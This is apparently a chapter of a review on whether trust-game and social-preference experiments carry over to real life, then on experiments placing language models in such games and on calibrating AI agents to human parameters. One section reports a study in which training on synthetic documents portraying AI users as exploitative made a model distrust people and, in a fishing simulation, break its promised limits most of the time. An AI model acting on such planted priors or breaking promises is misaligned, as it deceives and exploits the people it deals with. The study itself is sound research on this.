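Asking people how trusting they are would be much cheaper than having them play a trust game. The long-running American General Social Survey asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) compared Harvard students' answers with their play in a trust game. Students who said that people can be trusted were more trustworthy as second movers, but no more trusting as first movers. Past behaviour, such as lending money to friends, better predicted how much a first mover sent.

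Karlan found much the same among Peruvian borrowers, although his evidence on play in the game is weaker. He scored borrowers on the trust question and two others, about whether people are fair and whether they are helpful. Borrowers who scored one point higher were 5.5 percentage points less likely to drop out. Scores did not predict savings or how many coins first movers passed.

A likely reason is that people asked about strangers think of themselves. Li and colleagues found that trustworthy people believe others are like them, which would explain why the answers reveal the respondent's own honesty. Karlan's results also fit this explanation. When he asked the same questions about the woman's own lending group, which she knew far better than society at large, her answers predicted neither default nor dropping out. A designer who used survey trust to decide how much an agent should risk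 would be basing the first mover's behaviour on a measure of how second movers behave.

### Donations and favours

Baran, Sapienza and Zingales (2010), in *Can we infer social preferences from the lab*, also found that second movers' returns predict behavior outside the laboratory, in this case whether business students later gave money to their school. Such a gift resembles the second mover's choice because it repays an earlier benefit. But a school isn't a stranger, and people may have many other reasons to give to one, such as pride or a wish to stay in touch with classmates.

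The broadest test comes from Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*. They thought most earlier studies compared one game with one outcome, which makes it easy to publish only the links that appear. According to the working paper, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015), 363 people, mostly current and former London students, came to a laboratory on three days of one week. On the second day, they played trust games and several other games about sharing and cooperation.

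On the third day, the participants did an unrelated task and received £30 in notes and coins, so that everyone had change. On the way out, each met a research assistant who, depending on the week, asked them to carry two boxes downstairs, to lend him a phone, or to give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself. Of those asked, 88 per cent carried the boxes and 70 per cent lent the phone. Between a third and three fifths gave money, depending on the cause.

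Game behaviour barely predicted who would help. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the published version, reports that only one of 40 correlations was statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance, and that none was significant after a correction for the number of tests. The one significant correlation, 0.54, was between the amount first movers sent and their gifts to the children's charity, and Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez regard it as a fluke. They also combined earlier published and unpublished studies and found that about a third of the reported correlations were significant.

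However, the samples were small, with 44 to 73 participants in each situation, only half of whom had played as first movers in the trust game. If every true correlation were 0.2, samples of this size should still produce about nine significant results out of 40. The study is therefore evidence against every correlation being that large, but it can't rule out correlations as weak as the one in Peru. A sample of 50 people would detect a correlation of 0.13 only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times in five would take about 460 people.

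Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez did find weak links where they had more data. On the first day, participants had rated how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as carrying a stranger's belongings. Their scores correlated significantly with the amount they later returned in a trust game after a fixed transfer of £5, but the correlation was no higher than 0.2. People may overstate their good deeds, but a 20-item scale is less subject to chance than a single encounter in a corridor.

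It is also debatable whether behavior in a trust game should predict who carries boxes. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) reviewed papers in leading economics journals to see what real settings the researchers had in mind. Eight of the papers with trust games named a real setting. Three mentioned relations between employers and workers, two mentioned financial markets or investment, and none mentioned charity. By this standard, Karlan's loans are a fairer test of the trust game than donations to a collection bucket.

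The review also addresses a problem that had made the debate hard to settle. If a game fails to predict some behaviour, its defenders can say it was never meant to, and if it succeeds, they can find an analogy afterwards. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla propose that researchers choose outcomes from an agreed list, which they checked against a wider set of journals and a survey of experimental economists. The list only records what economists expect the games to predict, but using it would make failures harder to explain away.

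### Measurement error and stability over time

Part of the weakness may come from measuring each person only once. A second mover may return less than usual because she misread the instructions, and a generous person may refuse to carry boxes because he is late for a train. Such accidents hide part of any link between the two kinds of behaviour. The standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{game}} \times R_{\text{field}}}$$

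where *R*, the reliability of a measure, is the correlation one would get by measuring the same people twice.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.4, a single game has a reliability of 0.5, and one day's helpfulness has a reliability of 0.2. A researcher would then observe a correlation of about 0.13. If she averaged seven rounds of the game and 14 days of helpfulness, the reliabilities would rise to about 0.88 and 0.78, and the observed correlation to about 0.33.

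Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) used a design of this kind in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*. (This is not the Wang who proposed K.) They had people play three games on seven occasions and report their good deeds over 14 days. Single games predicted single deeds poorly, as in the London study, but averages of many rounds predicted averages of many deeds much better.

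This is a good reply to the claim that the games measure nothing. It helps less with an agent that meets someone only once, because the accidents that blur the measurement also affect the encounter being predicted. It also doesn't explain Karlan's result for first movers, in which the women who passed more saved less. Random error pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't turn a positive one into a negative one, so unless the result is due to chance, it must reflect some real difference between the women.

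The formula also makes repeated measurements of the same people useful, since a measure that changes a lot between sessions cannot rank people reliably. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of experimental and survey measures of risk, time, and social preferences*, followed villagers in Paraguay over several years. The villagers' survey answers about social behaviour were fairly stable, but their behaviour in experimental games was not. Bruhin and colleagues' estimates were steadier, except for reciprocity to kindness, but they had far more choices from each person and only three months between sessions.

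Instability could mean that the game is a noisy measure or that people change, and two sessions are often not enough to tell which. A designer who wants an agent to copy its owner needs to collect many choices from the owner if the measure is noisy, and to keep collecting them over time if the owner changes.

### The Levitt and List critique

The best-known case against relying on these games comes from a 2007 paper by the economists Levitt and List. They contrast the games with physics experiments, whose results hold outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez summarise six complications that Levitt and List raise about social behaviour. Experimenters watch the players, whose choices are rarely anonymous. The context matters, and experimenters can't fully control it. The stakes and the participants differ from those in ordinary life. Games also restrict what players can do and for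 how long.

Scrutiny clearly matters in some games. In Cox and Deck's experiment, second movers returned less when the experimenter could not identify them. Baran and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how strongly people want others to approve of them. They found no evidence that this wish distorted play in the trust game, but did find that it affected behaviour in the field. A designer therefore can't correct a laboratory estimate simply by lowering it, because the pressure to look good may be stronger outside the laboratory.

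The objection about who takes part is weaker. If kinder students were more likely to volunteer, experiments would make people in general look too kind. *Do lab experiments misrepresent social preferences* reports that students who gave more in an unrelated donation were no more likely to join experiments. A second comparison found that students and members of the general population behaved very similarly in a trust experiment, and Karlan's participants were borrowers rather than students.

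Karlan's study is also evidence against the strongest version of the points about stakes and restricted choices. He learned something, though only a little, about a year of loan payments from a game with three coins and one decision per player. He learned nothing from it about how much a woman would pay to avoid default when the sum was larger.

The most serious objection is that a person's conduct depends on who the partner is, as the same Karlan data show. First movers passed 9 percentage points more of their money to someone who lived within a ten-minute walk, and 20 points more to someone from the same small church. When both women were indigenous, the first mover passed 24 points more than in the comparison group of pairs. These differences are large compared with anything the games have predicted about individuals. Calibrating an AI agent that isn't a neighbour or a fellow churchgoer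 therefore requires knowing which of these partners, if any, people will treat it like.

The economist Colin Camerer answered Levitt and List in *The Promise and Success of Lab–Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2011). He argued that most experiments aim to test general theories about what affects behaviour, and that there is no single outside setting they should match. An experiment can show that people return more when someone has chosen to trust them, for example, even if it doesn't measure how often employees steal. He also argued that laboratory and field results usually agreed when experimenters had deliberately matched the laboratory task to the field setting.

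The studies here give some support to his second point. Repaying a loan and giving to one's own school both resemble returning money to someone who took a risk or did a favour, and second movers' choices helped predict both. Carrying boxes for a stranger resembles it much less. In Karlan's study, contributions to a shared fund in a separate public-goods game did not predict repayment either, which suggests that a game needs to have more in common with the outside task than a general call for decency. But there are only three studies, and it is easy to find a resemblance after seeing the result.

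His first point is harder for a designer to use. Someone testing a theory may only need to know that a cause works in the expected direction, but calibration requires the size of the effect in one particular setting. Camerer says most experiments do not set out to make that kind of claim.

### Differences between populations

If an agent is meant to resemble people in general, its designer may only need to know how honest people are on average in the place where the agent will work. It may then not matter whether the games can identify honest individuals.

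*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports national averages from the Global Preferences Survey, in which about 80,000 people in 76 countries answered questions about risk, patience, altruism, trust and how they respond to kindness and unkindness. The researchers chose the questions whose answers best predicted German students' choices in paid experiments. The trust question asks how far a person assumes that others have only the best intentions, so it measures a belief and involves no money.

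People differed much more within countries than between them, so an agent set to a national average would fit many of that country's citizens badly. Using such an average also assumes that questions which predict the behaviour of students in Bonn measure the same thing in other countries.

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, observed behaviour directly. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other public places in 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case holding business cards with the owner's email address, and some also held the equivalent of about 13 dollars. The person at the counter, unaware of the experiment, could contact the owner or keep the wallet.

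Deciding whether to report a lost wallet is similar to the second mover's choice, except that the owner has not chosen to trust anyone. People reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. In the three countries where the researchers also tested wallets containing about 94 dollars, the rate rose from 46 per cent with no money to 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger one.

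*What Do Lost Wallets Tell Us About Survey Measures of Social Capital?*, a later paper by the same team, found that people reported more wallets in countries where more survey respondents said that most people can be trusted. As in the Harvard and Peruvian result, a question about trusting others works as a measure of trustworthiness, this time across countries.

Emailing the owner is an imperfect test of honesty, though, because someone who rarely uses email at work may keep a wallet safe and wait for its owner to come back. Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and checked whether the wallet was still there, and by that measure people looked considerably more honest. A country's average can therefore depend on which action researchers count, even when they measure real behaviour.

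### Averages, rankings and parameters

The claim that trust games "hold" outside the laboratory may mean that group averages carry over, that people who are more trustworthy in the game are also more trustworthy elsewhere, or that a parameter fitted in the game accurately predicts behavior elsewhere. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

As with the comparisons between laboratory games, averages can match even when individuals' behaviour does not. A game can also give the wrong average but still help predict who will repay. Suppose 60 per cent of people return money in a game and 90 per cent repay a private loan, including everyone who returned money in the game. The game underestimates the repayment rate, but people who returned money are more likely to repay than those who did not. Neither kind of match establishes that a given K or weight on the other player's payoff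 caused the behaviour.

The ranking of countries by their averages seems to hold up fairly well between surveys and lost-wallet studies, but the average rates themselves do not carry over from one request to another, even among the same people. In the London study, close to half of the second movers returned nothing after a transfer of £5, yet seven in eight of those asked to carry boxes did so. The difference is not surprising, since carrying light boxes costs no money, but it means a designer can't treat the return rate from one task as the general level of human decency and use it in another.

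Second movers' rankings in the game only weakly predict their rankings outside the laboratory. A correlation of 0.13 could help a bank estimate its losses across thousands of borrowers, if it could get them all to play honestly. It would be a poor reason to refuse any one applicant a loan, and applicants would presumably return more once they knew that the game affected their credit. Measuring people repeatedly would give better rankings. For first movers, the Peruvian result suggests that ranking people by the amount they send may rank them by their willingness to take risks.

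The numerical parameter has the least support. To show that it holds outside the laboratory, a researcher would have to fit it in the game, put the sums at stake in the outside task into the same utility function, and predict what people do without refitting it. None of these studies does that. Karlan's 6 percentage points come from the bank's records, and a lender could not have calculated them from the game data alone. At best, the lender would have known that people who return more are likely to be better borrowers.

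The wallets do allow a check on one form of the parameter. Let *m* be the money in the wallet and *e* the trouble of contacting the owner, expressed in dollars. If honesty is worth a fixed K dollars to someone, she reports the wallet when

$$K > m + e$$

so fewer people should report it as *m* grows. More people did. Suppose instead that the value of honesty grows with the sum, and is worth *k* times *m*. She then reports the wallet when

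$$k > 1 + \frac{e}{m}$$

If avoiding the trouble of reporting a wallet is worth 5 dollars to her, *k* must exceed 1.37 for a wallet with 13.45 dollars but only 1.05 for one with 94 dollars. More people should therefore report the wallet with more money, and more did.

This fits the earlier reasons for tying K to the stakes, but it does not give a value for *k*. The people at the counters may also have disliked feeling like thieves, and feared being caught more than players in an anonymous game do. To estimate *k* for an agent that handles lost property, a designer would need to vary the sum and the trouble separately in that task. She could use the form of the equation from laboratory work, but not its value of *k*.

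## Experiments with language models as players

A designer who wants an AI system to play like people needs to know how it plays before anyone adjusts it. Most of the systems researchers have tested are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to follow instructions. The experimenter describes the game in a written prompt and takes the model's move from its reply. When researchers report that a model "expects" 15 dollars back, they mean that it gave this figure when asked.

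Running one model through thousands of games is not equivalent to sampling thousands of people. The software picks each word of a reply partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The spread of amounts over 600 runs comes from this randomness and from any differences between the prompts. More runs give a more precise average for that model with that prompt, but no information about other models or prompts.

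### The first trust games with models

In *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, Johnson and Obradovich (2022) had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, move first in a game against Johnson. In the prompt, Johnson offered to buy a fixed number of tokens, the units in which OpenAI sells use of its models, if the model wrote "B", or anywhere from zero to three times that number if it wrote "A". Writing "A" counted as trust. Other prompts described the same choice as hypothetical. The researchers ran each version once at each of 110 stakes.

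The model trusted in 103 of the 110 runs with real payments and in 26 of the hypothetical ones. In a second experiment, with automated play and more uniform wording, the figures were 77 and 45. When a random process rather than Johnson would set the number of tokens, the model took the gamble in at most 10 of 110 runs. There was no human comparison group.

The payments cannot explain the difference, because Johnson paid OpenAI after the model had replied, and a purchase does not alter the model. The model received only the prompt, so the experiment compares its responses to two descriptions of a game. The gap between those responses shrank from 70 percentage points to 29 in the experiment with more uniform wording.

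Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, tested whether models could stand in for people in experiments. They had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, job and background, and gave these to GPT-4 and a range of older or smaller models. The models had to state the character's beliefs, desires and intentions before making a decision. Xie and colleagues called a model's trust human-like if it responded, as people's trust does, to the prospect of repayment, the risk, and whether a person or a lottery decides the outcome. They also looked for similar patterns over repeated rounds. GPT-4 did well on all of these. Llama2-13b did not send more when the second mover could return money than when she could not, and Vicuna-13b did not respond to risk.

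By this standard, a model can be human-like while responding far more or less strongly than people do. GPT-4 sent $6.90 when the second mover could return money and $6.30 when she could not. By Cox's subtraction, trust accounts for only 60 cents of what it sent, compared with $2.34 for the people in his experiment. Its average was within a dollar of the human one, but most of that amount reflected generosity. In the lottery comparison, the model responded more strongly than people did. Offered a 46 per cent chance of winning, 72 per cent of its personas took the chance when a person decided the outcome and 21 per cent when a lottery did, compared with 54 and 29 per cent of people.

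Mei and colleagues (2024) used "human-like" in another sense, comparing whole distributions of choices. According to Teo's summary of their work in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), ChatGPT-4 reproduced human distributions in games of trust, fairness and cooperation, though it showed some tendency to be more cooperative and altruistic than people.

The personas may have made GPT-4 more generous. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard through their public websites, first without a persona and then with instructions to play a selfish or an unselfish person. Both players started with 12 points. The first mover could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the amount sent was tripled. The human comparison data came from 82 women in an earlier laboratory study of testosterone.

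When the models had no persona, their first moves in a single round were close to the women's. They differed more from the women in the amounts they returned and in their play over six rounds. ChatGPT-4 sent much less than GPT-4 had sent with Xie and colleagues' personas, and reached a similar level only when told to be unselfish. When told to be selfish, all three models sent and returned less than people. Instructions to be selfish or unselfish changed play more than the choice of model or game version did.

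Ou and colleagues collected 600 to 700 single-round games for each model and persona, but that count overstates the evidence. The chatbots played both roles and produced 30 games per request, so each set came from little more than 20 requests. A model can also base later games in a reply on earlier ones.

### What models expect second movers to return

How much a first mover should send depends on how much he expects to get back, so a designer also needs to know the return a model predicts. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates this by feeding a model's own answers back to it.

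The model receives five past exchanges from an investment game, in which first movers sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, and predicts what fraction the next second mover will return. If it predicts 0.7, a computer generates five new exchanges in which each dollar received is returned with probability 0.7. The model receives only these new exchanges, with no record of its earlier prediction, and predicts again. The computer uses that prediction to generate the next five exchanges, and so on.

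The method works because five exchanges are limited evidence. Someone who already has an expectation will move only part of the way towards what they show. The five second movers receive 75 dollars between them. If the prior expectation is a return rate of *r*₀, and it counts for as much as having seen *N* earlier dollars, the new estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{75 \times \text{observed rate} + N \times r_0}{75 + N}$$

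With *N* = 25 and *r*₀ = 0.4, an observed rate of 0.8 leads to an estimate of 0.7. The next two estimates are, on average, 0.625 and 0.57. Each set of exchanges depends only on the last estimate, so the influence of the starting value fades and the answers settle around 0.4.

Yan and colleagues tested 20 models, running 270 chains of 30 steps on each, from nine starting values. The answers usually settled within 20 steps. They compared the answers with Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, in which second movers returned 37.2 per cent on average. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people make. Even a small difference can determine whether a first mover should send anything, because he breaks even when the second mover returns a third. The answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B formed two separate clusters.

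One weakness of the human benchmark is that it describes the averages of whole experiments, while individuals vary much more. Most second movers in Berg and colleagues' first group returned either almost nothing or more than the first mover had sent. A model whose answers form two clusters might therefore describe individual second movers better than GPT-4.1 does, although it scores worse on this comparison.

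The spread of a model's answers is also hard to interpret. In theory, it matches the model's uncertainty only if each answer is a random draw from the model's updated beliefs. If the model always gave its best estimate instead, its answers would still settle around the right average, but in the example above their spread would be about a third too narrow.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4.1's expectation of others predicts what it returns itself. They had it play second mover after it saw one past exchange. Predictions based on its own expectation were typically off by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for predictions based on the human benchmark, so using its expectation improved the predictions only slightly.

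The expected return also depends on who the first mover is. GPT-4.1 predicted that second movers would return between 30 and 45 per cent to named people and occupations, including Elon Musk, Mahatma Gandhi, a doctor and an AI. In a separate test with invented characters, it predicted 18 per cent for someone described as neither warm nor competent and 45 per cent for someone described as both. Warmth accounted for most of the difference. Yan and colleagues suggest that people may judge these first movers in the same way, but did not test this.

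### Training on descriptions of AI users

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, examined one possible source of such expectations, the descriptions of AI users in a model's training text. They generated sets of news articles, research papers, forum threads and other documents about how people use AI assistants. The sets covered the same tasks and settings but gave the users different motives. Most users in the prosocial set wanted to help others, while most in the antisocial set wanted to exploit them. They then trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on one set each, with three runs per set.

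The trained models moved first in an investment game with 10 dollars. Without information about the partner's past conduct, the prosocial models predicted larger returns than the antisocial ones did and sent more to people and to AI users. The difference was smaller when the partner was an AI agent.

Kumar and colleagues also showed the models a record of ten past exchanges in which the partner, or a random device that decided in the partner's place, had returned a lot or very little:

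| Who decides the return, and the record | Prosocial models sent | Antisocial models sent |
|---|---|---|
| Person, high returns | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI user, high returns | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device, high returns | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, low returns | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, low returns | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The antisocial models' distrust thus applied to people, especially AI users. This looks like betrayal aversion, but the last row is hard to reconcile with any sensible attitude to money, because a device that returns very little is a bad bet, and whatever it does not return goes to the other player, whom these models supposedly distrust.

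Expected returns alone do not explain how much the models sent. When an AI user had a record of high returns, both sets of models expected about $15 back from sending the full $10, yet the prosocial models sent $8.60 and the antisocial models sent $3.70. Correcting only the antisocial models' forecasts would therefore not close this gap. Generosity may account for part of it, since the prosocial models also gave more to an AI user that could not return any money, though the antisocial models' gifts varied a lot between training runs.

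The general pattern has several exceptions. When the models had no record of their partner, even the antisocial ones sent more than the original Qwen3-32B, although they scored lower on a trust questionnaire than the other trained models. Both sets of models sent nothing to a partner with a record of three low-return exchanges, but the prosocial models sent some money when the record showed ten, even though that partner had exploited people for longer. Kumar and colleagues also repeated the experiment with another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Its prosocial version again sent more to a stranger ($3.40 against $1.10), but expected slightly less back. Its antisocial version sent less than the original model, whereas Qwen's had sent more.

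These models never played as second mover. The nearest evidence about their trustworthiness comes from a simulation in which five agents fish from one lake for up to 12 months and discuss their catches. The fish stock recovers each month if the agents leave enough. None of the 15 groups with one antisocial model sustained the stock for all 12 months, while 14 of 15 did with a prosocial model in its place. In the months after the antisocial agent had promised a limit, it exceeded that limit 82 per cent of the time.

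The study shows that a model's baseline can change with its training text. When antisocial documents made up 1 per cent of the text in this extra training, the model endorsed the antisocial view of users in 64 per cent of tests, compared with 13 per cent after training on ordinary web text. An estimate made for one version of a model may therefore be out of date for the next. The study has no human comparison, so it cannot show which version is closer to people.

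### First moves and later rounds

Bin Tareaf (2026) also studied repeated play in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, across 12 open models and 9,115 runs. The models played several classic games in groups or pairs, and Bin Tareaf compared the results with published human averages. One of the games was a trust game, but the main findings come from the others.

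In the public-goods game, each of four players receives 20 points a round and decides how many to put in a common pot. Every point in the pot gives each player 0.4 points, so contributing raises the group's total but leaves the contributor with fewer points. People typically start by giving about half and give less as the rounds go by. In the first round, 8 of the 11 models with enough data came within 10 percentage points of the human figure, according to a statistical test whose margin Bin Tareaf had fixed in advance. In the tenth round, when people give about 15 per cent, none of them came that close. By then, seven models were giving more than at the start, three were giving exactly the same, and one was giving less.

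Even the agreement between models and people in the first round may be weak evidence that they behave alike. Qwen3-14B's groups contributed exactly half on average in every run. People average about half because some give a lot and others give little, but a model can reach the same average by always choosing the midpoint.

In Teo's experiments with the Qwen 2.5 models, contributions also stayed flat or rose at every size, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. He tested 360 combinations of model size, temperature, prompt and other settings, each with 24 groups of four, and compared the results with data from 96 people. The models gave more when the prompt left the number of rounds open than when it fixed the number, but even with a fixed number they did not give less in the last round. Teo concludes that the models choose a contribution level that suits the kind of game and keep to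 it, without revising their beliefs from round to round.

Xie and colleagues looked for three patterns in GPT-4's play of a repeated trust game: second movers return more than first movers sent, the share returned stays fairly stable, and the amounts do not fluctuate sharply. GPT-4 showed each pattern in at least 14 of 16 pairs. But a program that sent 5 dollars and returned 7 in every round would show all three without learning anything about its partner, so these results do not establish that GPT-4 did.

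Bin Tareaf also varied the prompts. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama-3.1. Such changes, which give the model no new information, had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content, such as adding a self-interested persona or an instruction to reason step by step, had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

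Another test examined whether models respond to the payoffs or repeat results they have read about. In the ultimatum game, people often reject offers below about a third of the money, although rejecting leaves them with nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting paid 40 points out of 100, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Only one of the 12 models, a version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to reason at length, consistently rejected those offers. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, as though it were applying the human threshold from the original game. If a researcher used those choices to estimate the model's dislike of inequality, the estimate might reflect a remembered result instead of how the model weighs payoffs.

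Bin Tareaf used models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card and warns that the results do not establish how the most capable models behave. But the results do cast doubt on using a model's first moves as evidence that it will go on to play like a person.

### Fitting preferences and errors together

None of these studies shows what a language model is trying to achieve when it doesn't choose the option with the highest payoff for itself. It might put weight on the other player's payoff, fail to look ahead, or make mistakes. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fit a utility function and a description of these errors at the same time. They call the combination the Preference-Behavior Model.

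The experiments use three social dilemmas, games in which each player's own interest conflicts with the common interest. The first is a two-player public-goods game. In the second, the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall short of a target. In the third, the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. None of the three is a trust game, because the players choose at the same time and neither can send the other money and wait to see how much is returned.

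The language model plays one to five rounds against a programmed partner, choosing a number from 0 to 10 each time. Choices also raise or lower an environmental score that pays neither player. If *X* is the model's money, *Y* the partner's and *E* the environmental score, its utility is

$$U = \tfrac{1}{10}\left\{\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E\right\}$$

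Here θ*ₘ* is the weight on money and θ*ₐ* is the share of that weight placed on the partner's money. The other two weights are for equality and the environment. A negative θ*ₑq* means that the model favours unequal payoffs. The absolute values of the weights on money, equality and the environment must add up to 1. Without this rule, doubling all three weights and halving the precision λ would give the same choices, so no data could determine the scale of the weights or the value of λ.

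Suppose that in the last round of the public-goods game, each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. A player who considers only the two players' monetary payoffs gives up 0.6 tokens to provide the partner with 0.8, so he contributes if 0.8θ*ₐ* exceeds 0.6(1 − θ*ₐ*), or θ*ₐ* is above about 0.43.

The probability of each choice *c* is then

$$P(c) = (1-\varepsilon)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{far}}(c) + \omega\, p_{\text{near}}(c)\right] + \frac{\varepsilon}{11}$$

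Both *p* terms follow the logit rule with precision λ, but *p*_far takes the remaining rounds into account and *p*_near only the current one. The parameter ω is how often the model considers only the current round, and ε is how often it picks one of the 11 numbers at random. Two more parameters account for discounting of later rounds and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice.

A low contribution could come from selfish preferences (a small θₐ) or from planning errors (a large ω). A researcher who assumed perfect planning would mistake the errors for selfishness. Abels and colleagues instead use all the choices to estimate which combinations of preferences and errors are plausible.

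The players were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played with no persona and with 24 personas that described different priorities in words, such as caring only about one's own money. Each combination of model, persona and game had 500 scenarios. Of these, 100 were run ten times and the other 400 once, giving 1,400 runs per combination before any invalid replies were excluded.

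#### Standard instruments against play

The same models also answered 15 sets of choices meant to measure preferences directly. Ten were established instruments, including the choices between divisions of money from Bruhin and colleagues, and five were new. Researchers rely on such instruments, so they would be an obvious and easy way to measure a model before calibrating it.

When the models had no persona, the instruments gave a misleading picture. According to the instruments, all three models weighed the partner's money about as heavily as their own. In the games, θ*ₐ* was close to zero for every model, and the environmental weight was also much lower. When Abels and colleagues used the instruments' estimates to predict final-round choices, the models earned more for themselves than predicted in every game. Poor planning cannot explain this, because nothing follows the final round.

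The difference would matter in Smith and Wilson's trust game, though nobody has run this test. If we ignore equality, a second mover with this utility function returns money only when θ*ₐ* is above 0.5. Based on the estimates from the instruments, these models would be close to indifferent, while based on the estimates from the games, they would keep the 40 dollars. But the function has no term for reciprocity, so it could not represent a model that returns money because someone chose to trust it.

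#### Personas and transfer between games

The estimates for personas broadly matched their instructions. Personas told to care only about their own money had an average θ*ₐ of 0.05 in the games, and those told to care only about the partner's had 0.93. The estimates reflected intermediate instructions less clearly. Personas meant to put a third of their weight on money had almost the same average as those meant to put half on it, 0.47 and 0.48. The persona meant to care only about the environment had an environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

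Estimation error alone does not explain these departures from the instructions. Abels and colleagues predicted scenarios left out of the fitting better with fitted preferences than with the intended ones, even after refitting the error parameters for the intended preferences. Fitting both the preferences and the error parameters also gave better predictions than fitting only the preferences and assuming near-perfect play.

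Parameters fitted in one game kept some predictive value in the others. Abels and colleagues used the preferences and errors fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. As a baseline, they used the predictions for a nearly perfect player with the preferences the persona described. In most cases, the transferred parameters predicted the chosen number at least as often as this baseline did. The exceptions were transfers to the common-pool game for Qwen and from the common-pool to the public-goods game for Muse. The collective-risk game was the best source for predicting the other two.

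This is encouraging for calibration, but the baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a nearly perfect player is a poor model of a language model that makes mistakes. Andrews and colleagues' transfer deterioration would be a stricter test, because its benchmark is a model refitted to the new game. The averages also come from models with personas, whose prompts contained the same instruction in both games, so the instruction itself may explain part of the transfer.

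A trust game would be a harder test, because the first mover's choice depends on both its preferences and its beliefs about what the partner will do. The prompts here told each model exactly what rule its partner followed, so the estimates did not need to separate the two.

### What an estimated preference describes

A value of θ*ₐ* near zero means that a model's choices resemble those of an agent that ignores its partner's payoff. Calibration requires this value to stay much the same when irrelevant details change. It does not require the model to represent selfishness internally, and a value near zero need not mean that it does.

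Suppose a model playing second mover returns money in 70 per cent of runs when the prompt lists "return" first and in 30 per cent when it lists "keep" first. This is as large as the shift in Llama-3.1's cooperation. In the game where returning costs 15 dollars, the logit rule gives

$$\lambda (K_2 - 15) = \ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$$

for the first order and −0.85 for the second. If λ is 0.1, the value of returning money is 23.50 dollars with one order and 6.50 with the other. A researcher who tried only one order would report a precise and reproducible preference that vanishes when someone swaps two lines.

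Adding a parameter for the position of the options would handle this case and leave a K₂ of 15 dollars. But researchers can add such parameters only for details they have thought to vary. Abels and colleagues used a single wording for each game and persona, and acknowledge that their estimates might change with a different one. They also note that joint fitting does not guarantee a unique division between preferences and errors.

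A persona raises a different issue, because it is supposed to change the choices. If an agent's owner has told it to drive a hard bargain, a lower weight on the other player's money shows that it followed the instruction. The estimate then describes the model and the instruction together, and testing the model without the instruction reveals little about it. People's behaviour also changes with the role they are playing, but when Bruhin and colleagues measured the same students again three months later, they got much the same weights for most of them. A developer can replace a language model entirely in that time.

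A designer would therefore need to estimate the parameters with the prompt that the agent will use, and repeat the estimate with different wordings, option orders and descriptions of the partner. If the estimates barely change, she can compare them with human values and try to close the gap. If they change as much as K₂ does in the example, she has no stable baseline for that comparison and would first need to make the agent less sensitive to wording.

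## Training and prompting agents to match human parameters

Once a designer has a stable baseline for her agent and knows how its choices differ from people's, she still has to build the measured human parameter into the agent. She can include the parameter in a formula that the program maximises, train a language model on examples that follow from it, or describe it to the model in words. She can also skip the parameter and train the model directly on people's choices.

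### Agents with an explicit utility function

The most direct method is to program the utility function. Schwarting and colleagues (2019) did this for self-driving cars in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*. They estimated how much weight drivers put on other people's outcomes, and used the estimates in a planner that treats a merge or a left turn as a game between the car and the drivers around it. A driver who cares somewhat about others is more likely to let the car in, so the car uses the estimate to help judge whether to go.

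This method transfers human parameters exactly in a trust game. If a designer gives a program the strong altruists' weights from Bruhin and colleagues and a logit rule, the program plays as those weights imply, and she can calculate its choice probabilities in a new game in advance. Any mismatch with human play then comes from the estimated weights or the formula.

Such a program needs to know the payoffs, though. If a seller writes "I'll send the parts on Monday if you pay half now", someone has to turn the message into a payoff table. Language models can read the message itself, which is a good reason to try training or prompting them to match the human parameter instead, but the designer then can't set it exactly.

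### Learning to trust without human data

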